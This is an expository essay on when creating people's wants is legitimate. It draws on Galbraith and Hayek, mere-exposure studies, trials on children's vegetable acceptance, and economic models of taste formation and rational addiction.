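# Cultivated tastes and education as legitimate ways of creating new preferences

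## Created wants and the question of legitimacy

People are born with few wants and acquire the rest, often from others who mean to pass them on. Teachers, parents, advertisers and religious movements all create wants, and moral philosophers and economists have long argued about when doing so is legitimate. For example, a school may teach a girl to love poetry and then give her poems to read, and a tobacco firm may later teach her to crave cigarettes and then sell them to her. Both create a want and then satisfy it, so that alone cannot explain why most people approve of the school and condemn the firm.

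When someone has been given a new want, we can ask whether the thing is good for her, but also how she came to want it and how the people responsible treated her. Cigarettes, unlike poems, kill people, which is a good reason to object to them, but harm does not settle every case. A climbing instructor gives his pupils a taste that may kill them, and few people think he wrongs them. A recruiter who uses lies and lack of sleep to give a student a passion for some ritual does wrong her, even if the ritual is harmless.

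A desire (a "want" in older economics) is a pull towards having or doing something. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, which may rest on desires, tastes or values. A taste is a lasting disposition to enjoy or value a kind of thing, so a person can have a taste for jazz even on a day when she doesn't want to hear any. An acquired taste, such as a taste for blue cheese, is one that few people have before substantial exposure or training. A value is something a person believes matters, such as honesty or learning, and uses to judge her own desires and other people's conduct. Cultivation is creating a preference in a way that is legitimate towards the person who comes to have it, while the manufacture of wants is creating one in a way that wrongs or uses her. Anyone who applies either label has already judged the case on other grounds, so the label can't be used to decide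 it.

People also have second-order desires, or desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. University of Richmond's *Knight on Authority and Leadership* (2020) uses smokers who hope to quit to illustrate a view held by the University of Chicago economist Frank Knight. Knight thought that people do not start life with complete and stable tastes, and that they try to become better by their own standards. If he was right, some people would welcome a change in what they want, and may even pay someone to bring it about.

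Knight saw that this was a problem for economists, who usually take people's wants as given and ask how well some arrangement satisfies them. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, Knight (1922) doubted that wants could serve as fixed data at all and called them "the most obstinately unknown of all the unknowns" in economics. For example, the poetry lesson wasted the girl's afternoon if we judge it by what she wanted beforehand, but benefited her if we judge it by what she wants now. If we judge by later wants, a first packet of cigarettes would also seem to benefit her, because once she had become a smoker she would hate to go without.

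Some apparent changes of taste are only changes in information. If a thirsty woman learns that the café on the left sells lemonade, she will now prefer to turn left, but her thirst and her liking for lemonade have not changed. If she learns over a year to enjoy bitter coffee, she has a new taste. A rough test is to imagine that she had known all the facts from the start. She would have gone to the café, but she would still have disliked the coffee. The distinction blurs where only experience can supply the information. Nobody can tell her what olives taste like, and eating them may also change how they taste to her.

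Much of the economics of advertising concerns whether advertisements change people's preferences. Dunn and Anderson (2006), in *J.K. Galbraith's challenge to the accepted sequence*, describe three established positions. On the informative view, which they associate with the Chicago School, advertisements tell buyers about prices and products without changing their preferences. On the complementary view, preferences also stay the same, but the advertisement adds something to the product that people already valued, such as prestige. Advertising changes tastes only on the persuasive view. Some economists model even a growing appreciation of music as a skill built up while underlying preferences stay the same.

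### Galbraith's dependence effect

In *The Affluent Society* (1998, first published in 1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith made the best-known attempt to draw a large conclusion from the creation of wants. The idea that production shapes wants was already old. *The management of specific demand* (Dunn, 2011) opens with a passage from Alfred Marshall on how new activities give rise to new wants after the earliest stages of human development. Galbraith used the idea to argue against the belief that a rich country should keep treating the production of goods as its most urgent task. His argument has four steps.

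1. The usual case for producing more goods is that they satisfy urgent wants.
2. A want is urgent only if it is original with the person who has it. If someone must contrive it for her, it is not urgent, least of all when the contriving is part of producing the goods.
3. In a rich society, production creates many of the wants that it satisfies.
4. For that part of production, then, the urgency of the wants is no evidence that the production is urgent.

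Galbraith argued that production in rich societies creates wants both passively, through emulation ("One man's consumption becomes his neighbor's wish"), and actively, through advertising. He called this the dependence effect. By his later count, businesses spent about $110 billion on advertising in 1987, though he allowed that not all of this went toward creating wants. He added that a hungry man never needs to be told that he needs food. Only people well removed from physical want are open to persuasion, he argued, and he took this as a sign that what they come to want is not very urgent.

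He stated his conclusion in a cautious version and a bold one. In the cautious version, nobody can any longer assume that people are better off when production is higher, because higher production brings more wants along with more goods. In the bold version, the marginal utility of total output, leaving out advertising and salesmanship, is zero.

Galbraith argued that an activity deserves no credit for satisfying wants that it created. He did not distrust every want with a source outside the person, although his phrase "original with himself" suggests that he did. He imagined a man whom demons assail every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. These wants are absurd and come from outside, yet Galbraith thought the man was right to go and find the goods. He had doubts only if the man had cultivated the demons himself and his efforts to satisfy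 them stirred them up further. Then the man might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith made the same point with a philanthropist who begs for more hospital beds and never notices that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

### Hayek's reply and his concession

The economist Friedrich Hayek answered Galbraith in a short 1961 article, reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He accepted the factual premise and thought it went much further than Galbraith had noticed. Hayek wrote that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that we learn the rest by seeing what other people enjoy. He counted nearly all aesthetic feeling among these acquired tastes. If a want is unimportant because it is not innate, he argued, then "the whole cultural achievement of man is not important".

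Hayek's main example was literature. Nobody had an independent desire for novels before novels existed, and Hayek said that his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope certainly did not originate with him. He pointed out that schools try to instil a taste for literature in the young and even employ producers of literature to do it. He asked whether this want creation was reprehensible, and whether a pupil's love of poetry has zero utility because it would not exist without her teachers' efforts.

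This refutes the premise that an urgent want must originate with the person who has it, but a weaker form of the complaint about circular credit survives. A teacher cannot justify her poetry lessons merely by saying that they satisfy a desire for poetry if the lessons created that desire. She needs another reason, perhaps that a life with poetry is better than the life her pupil would otherwise have had. But Galbraith's bold conclusion fails, because the lack of one justification does not show that the thing is worthless. Without the contriving, the goods would be worth nothing to the buyer, just as poems would be worth nothing to someone who had never learned to read, but it does not follow that the goods are worth nothing to her now. Unlike the doctor's victims, who at best leave hospital no worse off than they started, a reader may end up much better off.

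Hayek also accused Galbraith of conflating two claims. The first, that wants "depend on" production, is true and fairly harmless, because people find out what they want partly by looking at what is on offer. The second is that producers *determine* wants. Hayek conceded that if a producer could "deliberately determine" what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity", but he denied that any producer can. Each producer competes with all the others and with many other influences, and the consumer still chooses among the rival offers. Even a consumer under pressure from a single producer would soon be influenced more strongly by her neighbours' example.

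The concession moves the argument from where a want came from to how much control someone had over it. That is progress, but control is an awkward test for Hayek's own example. The law requires children to attend school for years, and one teacher picks the books. Most people prefer the teacher's influence to that of a cigarette poster, even though the teacher comes closer to determining a taste.

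### Later defences of Galbraith

Murray Rothbard, an economist of Hayek's Austrian school, objected in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* that Galbraith had supported his claim about business only by repeating it. He predicted that almost nobody would turn down a few thousand dollars of extra income because they had nothing to spend it on. For decades, Galbraith's defenders could offer little in reply except the size of advertising budgets.

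Better evidence came from litigation, when a 1998 settlement with the attorneys general of 46 American states forced the tobacco firms to open more than 40 million pages of internal files. Anderson and Dunn (2006), in *Galbraith and the Management of Specific Demand*, studied about 200 of the documents, many of them about a project that Brown & Williamson began in 1980 to design and sell a low-tar cigarette for women aged 25 to 45. The firm's advertising agency sorted women smokers by psychological need and found a group who wanted excitement and experience. The first advertisements for the cigarette, Capri, were about how slim it was, and sales stayed flat. In the mid-1990s a new agency sold Capri as an escape from ordinary life. Pictures with neither a cigarette nor a model, which let each woman imagine herself in the scene, did better in later tests. The firm recorded a slight rise in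 the brand's profits.

These files are strong evidence of what the firm was trying to do, and they fit the informative view badly, since a smoker learns nothing about tobacco from a picture of an island. They are weaker evidence that the firm succeeded. Anderson and Dunn say they have not documented the campaigns' effectiveness, and a brand that sells poorly for years under professional management looks more like Hayek's struggling producer than Galbraith's powerful one. Galbraith had granted by 1967 that the management of demand "doesn't work perfectly". On Anderson and Dunn's reading, the firm attached its cigarette to an existing wish to escape rather than creating a want out of nothing.

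Nicotine turns that wish into a craving, and Hayek's essay does not consider addictive goods. He assumes that consumers remain free to choose among rival offers, which is more believable of people who read novels than of people who smoke twenty cigarettes a day. For addictive products, then, the condition in his concession comes closer to holding than he allowed.

Douglas (2016), in *Contrived desires, affluence, and welfare*, defends Galbraith on different ground. The economist A. C. Pigou had argued for moving wealth from rich to poor, and critics replied that nobody can prove that a poor person gains more from the money than a rich person loses. Douglas thinks the dependence effect removes the need for this comparison, since a rich person who gives up the means to satisfy a merely contrived want loses nothing real. He treats a contrived want as a kind of misinformation, a false belief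 about one's own preferences. This would explain why the poetry lesson is innocent, provided that the teacher tells no lies. It also makes the created want a mistake about an existing preference rather than a new preference. Chirat (2020), in *A reappraisal of Galbraith's challenge to Consumer Sovereignty*, takes Galbraith to have made the more radical claim that if production helps to form preferences, economists cannot simply use those preferences to judge what production achieves.

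### Five cases

Hayek was right on the narrow point that a want's coming from outside a person, even from someone who profits by satisfying it, does not make it worthless or show that anyone wronged the person. It does not clear the people who created the want either. Schools and firms both create wants in this way, so something else has to distinguish them. Philosophers have looked for that difference in the person's own endorsement of the want or in the absence of manipulation. In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, Crisp objects on the second ground that persuasive advertising works on people without their knowledge and takes away the possibility of decision.

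We can check any proposed test of legitimacy against five cases. In the first, a piano teacher takes on an eight-year-old boy whose parents chose the lessons. He would rather be outside, and for two years he practises only because he must, but at fifteen he plays for pleasure and is glad that nobody let him stop. The teacher earns her living from the lessons. In the second, a parent repeatedly serves spinach to a small child until the child likes it. The parent gains little, and the child is too young to agree to anything.

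A cigarette firm markets smoking to a young woman as a sign of independence, doesn't disclose what it knows about the risks, and can count on nicotine to keep her buying. A cult recruiter befriends a lonely student, gives him company and a purpose, and gradually separates him from everyone who might disagree. A year later the student says, sincerely, that he has never been so sure of what matters. His case is a problem for any test of legitimacy that relies on asking people whether they are happy with their new values.

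The last case is a music feed whose owners have tuned it to pick songs that keep a listener listening for as long as possible. Nobody at the company wants her to like one kind of music more than another, but her taste drifts because the software keeps whatever holds her attention and drops the rest. In *Preserving Consumer Autonomy through European Union Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Fassiaux (2023) counts personalised recommendation among the ways businesses now use AI to shape their users' preferences. In *Consumer Sovereignty in the Digital Society*, Chirat (2024) argues that behavioural online advertising strengthens the dependence effect. Hayek relied on consumers seeing many rival offers side by side. The listener can still close the app, but while it is open, a single supplier decides what she hears next.

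## How repeated exposure changes liking

People tend to like a thing more after encountering it several times, even if nobody rewards them or gives them a reason to like it. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect and have published hundreds of studies of it. Parents who keep serving spinach, firms that put the same poster on every corner and apps that replay a song all use repetition.

The social psychologist Robert Zajonc named the mere-exposure effect. Most of his initial evidence was correlational. For example, American high-school students liked roses much more than cowslips, and the word "rose" appears far more often in print. But people may grow roses and write about them because they already like them. To find out whether exposure or liking came first, Zajonc ran experiments in which he controlled how often people saw each thing (*Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, 1968).

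In the first experiment, 72 people believed they were learning to pronounce foreign words. Zajonc showed them invented seven-letter words, some only once and others up to 25 times. He then told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6. Different people saw different words most often, so the results could not be explained by some words sounding nicer. Words people had never seen averaged 2.56, and words they had seen 25 times averaged 3.61. All twelve words were rated more favorably with more exposure, as were all but one of a set of Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at, and nine of twelve faces from a university yearbook.

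Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling, whether from one to two or from ten to twenty, added about the same amount. Ten more exposures to a word that someone has already read a thousand times should therefore change almost nothing. Zajonc used this to explain why two other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words.

In *Exposure and Affect*, Bornstein (1989) pooled the studies of the next two decades and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in liking. That is a moderate effect by the standards of psychology, but far too small to determine what anyone likes. The effect was stronger for complex things than for simple ones, and when people saw many different things mixed together. Liking often stopped increasing after about ten exposures.

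Sometimes liking falls again. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, estimated 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rose and then declined. A simple equation for such a curve is

liking = *a* + *bn* − *cn*²

where *n* is the number of exposures and *b* and *c* are positive. At first the *bn* term dominates and liking climbs. It peaks when *n* equals *b*/2*c*, and after that each further exposure lowers it. Montoya and colleagues found this shape for things people saw but not for things they heard, and they concluded that none of the existing explanations of the effect fits the data adequately.

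### Why familiar things become more likeable

Zajonc's explanation was that animals and people are wary of anything new, and that the wariness fades if nothing bad happens. He cited the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who had watched young ravens fly up to a perch and stare at a strange object for hours before approaching it. To look for something similar in people, Zajonc measured their arousal by how strongly their skin reacted to nonsense words. The reaction to a word shrank over its first seven or eight appearances. A word that first appeared late in the session still produced a strong reaction, so people had not simply grown tired.

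Learned safety is a closely related idea. James Kalat and Paul Rozin proposed in 1973 that a rat that eats something new and doesn't fall ill comes to treat it as safe. There is some evidence for learned safety in children. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* (Mura Paroche, Caton and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Leann Birch gave 43 young children new fruits either to look at or to taste. Looking at a fruit made children prefer its appearance, but didn't affect their preference when they judged by tasting. Children who had tasted a fruit came to prefer its taste. This fits with learned safety, since looking at a fruit doesn't teach a child that it is safe to eat.

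Another explanation is that familiar things are easier to process. Psychologists call this ease "fluency". In one version of the theory, people enjoy the ease itself. In another, they notice the ease, don't realise that it comes from earlier exposure, and conclude that they like the thing. The second version predicts that the effect will be strongest when people don't remember the exposure. In a 1980 experiment, William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed polygons for a thousandth of a second, five times each. When people later compared an old polygon with a new one, they preferred the old one 60% of the time but identified it as old only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. However, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, cite more recent experiments in which the effect shrank or vanished when people were unaware of the exposure.

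Mrkva and Van Boven think that people come to like repeated things mainly because those things stand out from their surroundings. In their experiment, people liked items shown nine times more when the other items in the series appeared less often than when the others appeared more often. The absolute number of exposures made no significant difference in that experiment. If the same holds outside the laboratory, repetition does little for one advertiser among hundreds and much more for someone who controls most of what a person sees. That would support Hayek's view that competing producers cannot determine what people want, but it would be less reassuring about a parent who plans every meal or an app that picks every song.

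### Music that people attend to and music that they ignore

Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, tested how much the effect of exposure depends on attention. In their main experiment, 40 students heard 15-second excerpts of orchestral music 2, 8 or 32 times. Half of them had to name the lead instrument each time, so they listened closely. The other half heard the music faintly in the left ear while a Stephen King story played in the right, and had to listen for particular words in the story.

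The close listeners liked the music more after two hearings and most after eight, when their ratings averaged 4.65 out of 7. After 32 hearings they liked it no more than music they had never heard. Among the students who were following the story, liking was still rising at 32 hearings. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the orchestra with bare sequences of piano notes. Listening closely to these had no effect on liking. The inattentive students came to like the sequences they had heard most often, although they could barely tell which ones they had heard.

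The theory of mistaken fluency predicts the result for the piano notes. The orchestral results are harder to explain this way, because the inattentive listeners came to like the music more and recognise it better. Szpunar and colleagues suggest that people who listen closely to rich music gradually learn its structure, and become bored once there is nothing left to learn. The exact shape of the curve for music is uncertain, because each group had only 20 students and Montoya and colleagues did not find the same rise and fall for sounds across the wider literature.

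The early part of the curve does not seem to depend on where a listener grew up. PsyPost reports that in a study by Psyche Loui, American and Chinese listeners responded similarly to repetition of music that was unfamiliar to both groups.

### Vegetables

Small children reject many vegetables at first, and researchers have tested in dozens of trials whether repeated exposure changes this. In a Danish trial of the early 2010s, Helene Hausner and colleagues offered puréed artichoke ten times to children aged two and three. Holley, Farrow and Haycraft (2017), in *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood*, report that children given the plain purée ate 4.6 times as much by the end as at the start, and that the gain lasted six months. In a British trial with 72 children, which Mura Paroche and colleagues review, three tastings of plain artichoke were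 enough to raise intake. But an analysis of 332 children in Britain, Denmark and France found that individual children responded differently. Some learned to eat the purée, some finished it from the start, and others would not eat it despite repeated offers.

*Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children Through Taste Exposure, Sensory Learning* (Nekitsing, Hetherington and Blundell-Birtill, 2018) gives the usual estimate that a child needs eight to ten tastings, about a week apart, to come to like a food. Many parents give up sooner because they take a child's grimace as proof of dislike. Parents who keep offering the food have to treat several sincere refusals as provisional.

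In *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, Karagiannaki, Ritz and colleagues (2021) tried to find the best timing for repeated exposure to a food. They gave children aged three to six daikon, a white radish that few Danish children know. Three groups received it seven times, either twice a week, once a week or once a fortnight, while a control group received it only during the tests that every group took. Children rated it by choosing one of three faces, scored from 1 to 3.

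| Group | Liking at start | Liking after 6 months | Eaten at start | Eaten after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 2.0 | 2.5 | 30 g | 110 g |
| Once a week | 2.0 | 2.8 | 9 g | 82 g |
| Once a fortnight | 1.9 | 2.7 | 15 g | 90 g |
| Control | 2.0 | 2.7 | 13 g | 85 g |

Intake stopped rising somewhere between the fourth and sixth of the seven sessions. The result in the last row is harder to interpret. Karagiannaki and colleagues conclude that even the few tastings at the test sessions were enough, which may be right. But the children were also half a year older and bigger by the end, and no group went without daikon in between, so the trial cannot separate the two explanations.

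Repeated exposure can also make children more willing to try a food without making them like it more. *To Taste or Not to Taste* (Johnson and Johnson, 2025) reviews a study in Head Start, the American federal programme for young children from poor families. Betty Izumi and colleagues added certain fruits and vegetables to the menus of some centres twice a week for eight months. Compared with children at a centre without the extra servings, these children became more willing to try turnip, rutabaga and beetroot, three of the nine foods tested, but did not like any of the vegetables significantly more. Where the centres also taught lessons about the foods, with books, crafts and tasting activities, children came to like sweet potato, turnip and berries more than the comparison group did.

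Learning to like one vegetable also does not reliably lead a child to like others. The Danish children who came to like daikon showed no consistent change in their liking for broccoli, cauliflower, celeriac or beetroot. Brussels sprouts may be too bitter for repeated exposure alone to work. In a small American trial that Holley and colleagues review, repetition alone worked for cauliflower but not for sprouts, which children liked only after eating them with cream cheese.

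### Chilli and coffee

People can come to enjoy even chilli, which causes real pain. Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied how this happens in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans* (1980), with participants in the United States and in a Mexican village. The village families let small children have a little chilli at a time, without forcing them, among adults and older siblings who plainly enjoyed it. Within a few years the children were adding it to their own food. People who loved chilli still felt the burn and had come to like it, so numbness alone did not explain their preference.

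Repeated exposure alone cannot explain why people come to like chilli. Dogs and pigs in the village Rozin studied ate scraps seasoned with it every day, yet he found that they still preferred food without it. He thought people enjoy the burn partly because they know it is harmless, much as they enjoy the fear on a roller coaster, and he later called this benign masochism. A pig has no way of knowing that the burn is harmless. Children also learn from the people around them that chilli is something to enjoy.

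Coffee is bitter, and hardly anyone likes the first cup. People learn to like it partly because caffeine is rewarding. In *Reinforcing effects of caffeine and theobromine as found in chocolate* (2005), Smit and Blackburn gave people identically flavoured drinks, and those people developed a strong preference for the drink that contained caffeine and theobromine. Sugar, milk and the company of other coffee drinkers help too. Smokers learn to like cigarettes in a similar way, since the first is usually unpleasant and nicotine rewards the ones that follow. Most people regard a taste for coffee as harmless or even as a small accomplishment, so their objection to the tobacco firm cannot be that a drug helped create the taste.

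### Impressionists and bad art

Teachers of art and music also rely on repeated contact, and they usually believe that it lets their pupils perceive how good the works are. The psychologist James Cutting suggested that the liking may come from the exposure itself. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure* (2003), he briefly showed students lesser-known Impressionist paintings, and the students came to like them more. The Caillebotte of the title was a painter who left his collection of his friends' work to the French state. Cutting argued that exposure helps to keep the canon in place, because people grow fond of the paintings they see in museums and books, and that fondness is then a reason to keep showing them.

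But Cutting showed only good paintings, so his students might have been discovering their merits. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) repeated the basic design with paintings by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American known for glowing cottages, whom critics despise. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, two groups of students rated all the images at the end. The more the students had seen of the Kinkades, the less they liked them.

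If exposure created liking regardless of quality, the students should have come to like the Kinkades more as well. The result suggests that repeated viewing helped them notice what was wrong with the paintings. But the researchers chose their bad art in a somewhat circular way. They considered other paintings that struck them as bad, but dropped them when, after a while, "these paintings grew on us", reasoning that bad paintings should have become less likeable. This makes the general claim about bad art harder to test, though it does not explain away the students' response to the Kinkades. A fair test would need an independent way to decide which paintings are bad, such as the judgment of experienced critics.

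The students may also have disliked the Kinkades from the start and become surer of it. Mrkva and Van Boven found that exposure makes judgements both more extreme and more favourable. For something a person already dislikes, the first effect lowers liking and the second raises it. However, Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974), in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, found that even initially negative items gained from repetition, unless something unpleasant accompanied every exposure. A sugary painting may be unpleasant enough in itself to prevent that gain.

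Repeated exposure raises people's liking even for nonsense words and polygons, which have no hidden merits to discover, so it cannot work only by revealing quality. A symphony or a good painting does have more to discover, and repeated contact gives people the chance to do so. A music teacher can therefore claim that her pupils may hear more in a quartet by the eighth playing, but their growing affection doesn't prove that the quartet is good, since repetition alone would have produced some of it.

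### The parent and the advertiser

Advertisers used repetition long before psychologists measured its effects. Zajonc describes a 1963 experiment in which women saw slides of nonsense syllables, some more often than others, and then chose between boxes of nylon stockings branded with those syllables. They tended to choose the syllable they had seen more often. Zajonc also remarked that advertisers seldom rely on repetition alone and nearly always show the product next to something attractive. Parents also pair repetition with something appealing. In a British trial with 221 pairs of three-year-old twins, parents offered a disliked vegetable every day with a sticker as a reward, and the children came to eat and like it more than a control group did.

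Advertisers' use of repeated exposure isn't worse than parents' simply because people don't notice it working. A toddler doesn't know why spinach keeps appearing either, and the parent doesn't explain. An adult may also use the method on herself. A woman who wants to enjoy opera can play it while she cooks, knowing that she will like it better by the end of the month, and she wrongs nobody. If a shop plays the same recording while she browses, her taste may change in exactly the same way, though she never asked for it.

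Repeated exposure may make people like both a tobacco firm's poster and the spinach a parent serves more. Whatever is wrong with the poster must therefore be something other than the repetition, such as the firm's omission of what it knows about cigarettes.

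## Economic models of taste, habit and beneficial addiction

Economists usually assume that each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall noticed that music looks like an exception, because people who hear good music tend to want more of it. He answered that the rule holds only at a given moment, and that the listener himself changes over the years. He thought cleanliness and drunkenness also "grow on what they feed upon". His account allowed for changing tastes but gave economists no theory of how they change.

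In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone. They argued that people behave differently because they face different incomes and prices, where the price of a thing includes the time and skill it takes to enjoy it. On this view, a poetry teacher lowers the price of satisfying a taste her pupil already has, rather than creating a new one.

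### Music as a skill

In Stigler and Becker's model, people don't want concerts or recordings for their own sake. They want appreciation, which each listener produces for herself.

1. Her wellbeing depends on her appreciation of music, *M*, and on everything else she consumes, *Z*. The function *U*(*M*, *Z*) never changes.
2. She produces *M* from listening time, *t*, and music capital, *S*, which is her stock of training and experience. More capital makes each hour more productive.
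3. Her past listening builds *S*, and so does her education.
4. A unit of appreciation costs her *w*/*p* − *A*. Here *w* is the value of an hour of her time, *p* is the appreciation that one more hour produces, and *A* is the value of the future time she saves by building capital now.
5. As her capital grows, *p* rises and appreciation usually becomes cheaper, so she consumes more of it.

Economists call a stock like *S* consumption capital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of a woman's time is worth £12. As a beginner she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of string quartets, so each unit costs her £12 of time. A year later she gets two units from an hour, and the cost of each falls to £6. If her first hour also saves her £3 worth of time in later years, its net cost is £9. She then has a reason to listen to more quartets than she would for immediate pleasure alone.

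Stigler and Becker thought this explained more than saying that her taste had changed. Young people have more reason to invest in music because they have more years to enjoy the return. Educated people may listen to more of it because they build capital faster. The same reasoning might explain why old people keep to their customs while the young take up new ones, without assuming that the old are more rigid.

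An addiction is beneficial in this model if past consumption adds to the capital available later (∂*S*/∂*M* > 0), and harmful if it reduces that capital (∂*S*/∂*M* < 0, with *M* now standing for the harmful good). Stigler and Becker's example of a harmful addiction is heroin. The user wants euphoria, but each dose reduces his capacity for it, so euphoria becomes more expensive and he ends up with less of it. He may still take more heroin, because he needs a larger amount to feel anything. Stigler and Becker stressed that "harmful" refers only to the sign of this effect, and does not mean that the user is unwise or hurts anyone else.

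### The elasticity test

Whether people put in more hours or take more doses as an addiction develops depends on their elasticity of demand, the percentage by which they cut consumption when the price rises by 1%. In the invented example below, a listener and a drug user both start by consuming 10 units at £12 per unit. Experience then doubles what the listener gets from an hour and halves what the drug user gets from a dose. The figures leave out the effect of today's consumption on future costs.

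| Case after a year | Cost of a unit | Units of appreciation or euphoria | Hours or doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, elasticity 2 | £6 | 40 | 20 |
| Music, elasticity 0.5 | £6 | 14 | 7 |
| Drug, elasticity 2 | £24 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Drug, elasticity 0.5 | £24 | 7 | 14 |

The listener spends more time on music only if her demand is elastic, while the user takes more of the drug only if his demand is inelastic. Stigler and Becker used this difference to distinguish beneficial addictions from harmful ones. If people put more and more time or money into something, a strong response to price suggests that the addiction is beneficial, and a weak response suggests that it is harmful. Economists could estimate the elasticity by measuring how much people cut back when present and future costs rise together.

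This test is ingenious because it doesn't require anyone to question the addict or decide what is good for him. But Becker's later work makes it hard to use. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) concluded that long-run demand tends to be more elastic for addictive goods than for others, whether the addiction is harmful or beneficial. They gave a long-run elasticity of about 0.6 for cigarettes, which still looks harmful by this test. For liquor they reported higher elasticities, and evidence that even small tax rises considerably reduce deaths from cirrhosis. Someone applying the test to such figures might classify heavy drinking as a beneficial addiction.

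A more basic problem with the sign condition is that it ignores how a person came to have the addiction. Becker and Murphy list religiosity, along with jogging, among the beneficial addictions. The lonely student whom a cult recruiter befriended probably gets more out of each ritual than he did a year ago, so his consumption capital has grown. By this measure his addiction may well be beneficial too, however the recruiter treated him.

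### How early lessons can decide whether a taste takes hold

Becker and Murphy gave consumption capital an explicit equation. Leaving out any spending to speed up or slow down its decay, it is

d*S*/d*t* = *c* − δ*S*

where *c* is current consumption, *t* is now calendar time, and δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. A pianist adds to her stock by playing and loses some of it by forgetting.

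In their model, a good is addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. They call this adjacent complementarity. Near a steady level of consumption, it holds when

(σ + 2δ)*a* > *b*

Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, *a* is how much extra experience raises the value of consuming a little more, and *b* is how quickly further experience becomes less beneficial or more harmful. For drinking to be addictive, past drinking must raise the attraction of the next drink faster than it raises the future harm. Impatient people give less weight to that harm, so they are more prone to harmful addictions. Becker and Murphy expected joggers and religious people to be more patient, since the benefits of jogging and religion come later.

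In a steady state, consumption exactly replaces what fades, so that *c* = δ*S*. When the complementarity is strong enough, the steady state is unstable and a small change in either direction grows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that piano pupils lose a fifth of their accumulated experience each term. A pupil with 200 hours must play 40 hours a term to stay level, which is also how much she wants to play. Every ten extra hours of experience make a pupil want to play three more hours a term, but she needs only two more to stay level.

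A girl and her brother have identical preferences, but she has had 40 more hours of early lessons, so she starts with 220 hours and he starts with 180. In the first term she wants to play for 46 hours and needs only 44 to maintain her skill, so she improves and wants to play more. He wants to play for 34 hours and needs 36, so he gets worse and wants to play less. The gap between them grows by a tenth every term. After twenty terms she plays about 80 hours a term and he has given up.

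Real habits don't grow without limit, and Becker and Murphy showed how a stable level of consumption can exist above the unstable one. People then tend to consume either nothing or a lot, as they do with cigarettes and cocaine.

This supports the parents who made their eight-year-old practise, since two reluctant years may have taken him past the point where he would keep playing without being pushed. But a temporary push can also create a harmful habit. Becker and Murphy describe teenagers under peer pressure, and soldiers under stress in Vietnam, who took enough heroin or alcohol to stay addicted after the pressure had gone. A temporary push does not always create a lasting habit, since most veterans who had used drugs in Vietnam stopped after coming home.

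### Soap dispensers and gym visits

If habits work this way, a temporary reward should have lasting effects, and people who know a reward is coming should start building the habit before it arrives. Economists first looked for this foresight in market data, by checking whether smokers cut down before a price rise. That evidence is weak because milk also passes the standard statistical test for rational addiction, as Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst showed in 2004.

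Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017), in *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, ran an experiment with 2,943 households in 105 villages in West Bengal, India. Nearly all the households owned soap, but only 14% of the mothers said they used it before eating, and 57% of households explained without prompting that they did not have the habit. The researchers gave some households a soap dispenser with a hidden sensor that recorded the time of every press. Some of these also received fortnightly reports on their washing. Others received the reports and a ticket for each day they washed at dinnertime, and could exchange the tickets for household goods.

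According to Science News' *Small bribes may help people build healthy handwashing habits*, households with only a dispenser used it at 36% of dinnertimes, compared with 45% for those who received reports and 62% for those who earned tickets. Hussam and colleagues found that in the month after the tickets ended, households that had earned them still washed 22.5 percentage points more often than dispenser-only households. The gap shrank to 12 points over the next two months.

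The gap later disappeared, but the American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022) reports that it came back the following winter, when the households that had earned tickets washed nearly twice as often as the others. Becker and Murphy's simple equation does not predict this, because a stock that has faded does not restore itself. One could add an assumption, for example that the stock matters mainly when children are coughing, but a habit that depends on a seasonal cue seems a more natural description.

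To test for foresight, the researchers told some households nearly two months ahead when monitoring would begin and circled the date on their calendars. These households washed 5.2 points more often than households that expected no change, and 8 points more often in the last three weeks. Other households learned that their daily tickets would triple, but they did not start washing more. Hussam and colleagues point out that the increase itself raised washing by only about 2 points, so these households had little to prepare for. That is plausible, but only one of the two tests gave a positive result. The prospect of being watched may also have made people self-conscious straight away, though the researchers argue against this because their visits drew every group's attention to washing.

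Few people would object to handwashing as a habit, and children in the households with dispensers were ill less often and grew taller and heavier for their age. When the reports and tickets ended, however, the researchers told the families that the sensors were off but kept recording. They acknowledge that this was deception and say that two ethics boards approved it.

Experiments with exercise also found that people kept exercising after the payments stopped. In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) paid some University of Chicago students for a first gym visit, then offered them $100 to make eight more in four weeks. Over the seven weeks after the payments ended, these students went more than twice as often as students who had received no offer. The whole increase came from people who had not visited regularly before. In a second trial, in San Diego, everyone received $175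 but only some had to make eight visits. Attendance again rose in that group, so the extra money could not explain the habit.

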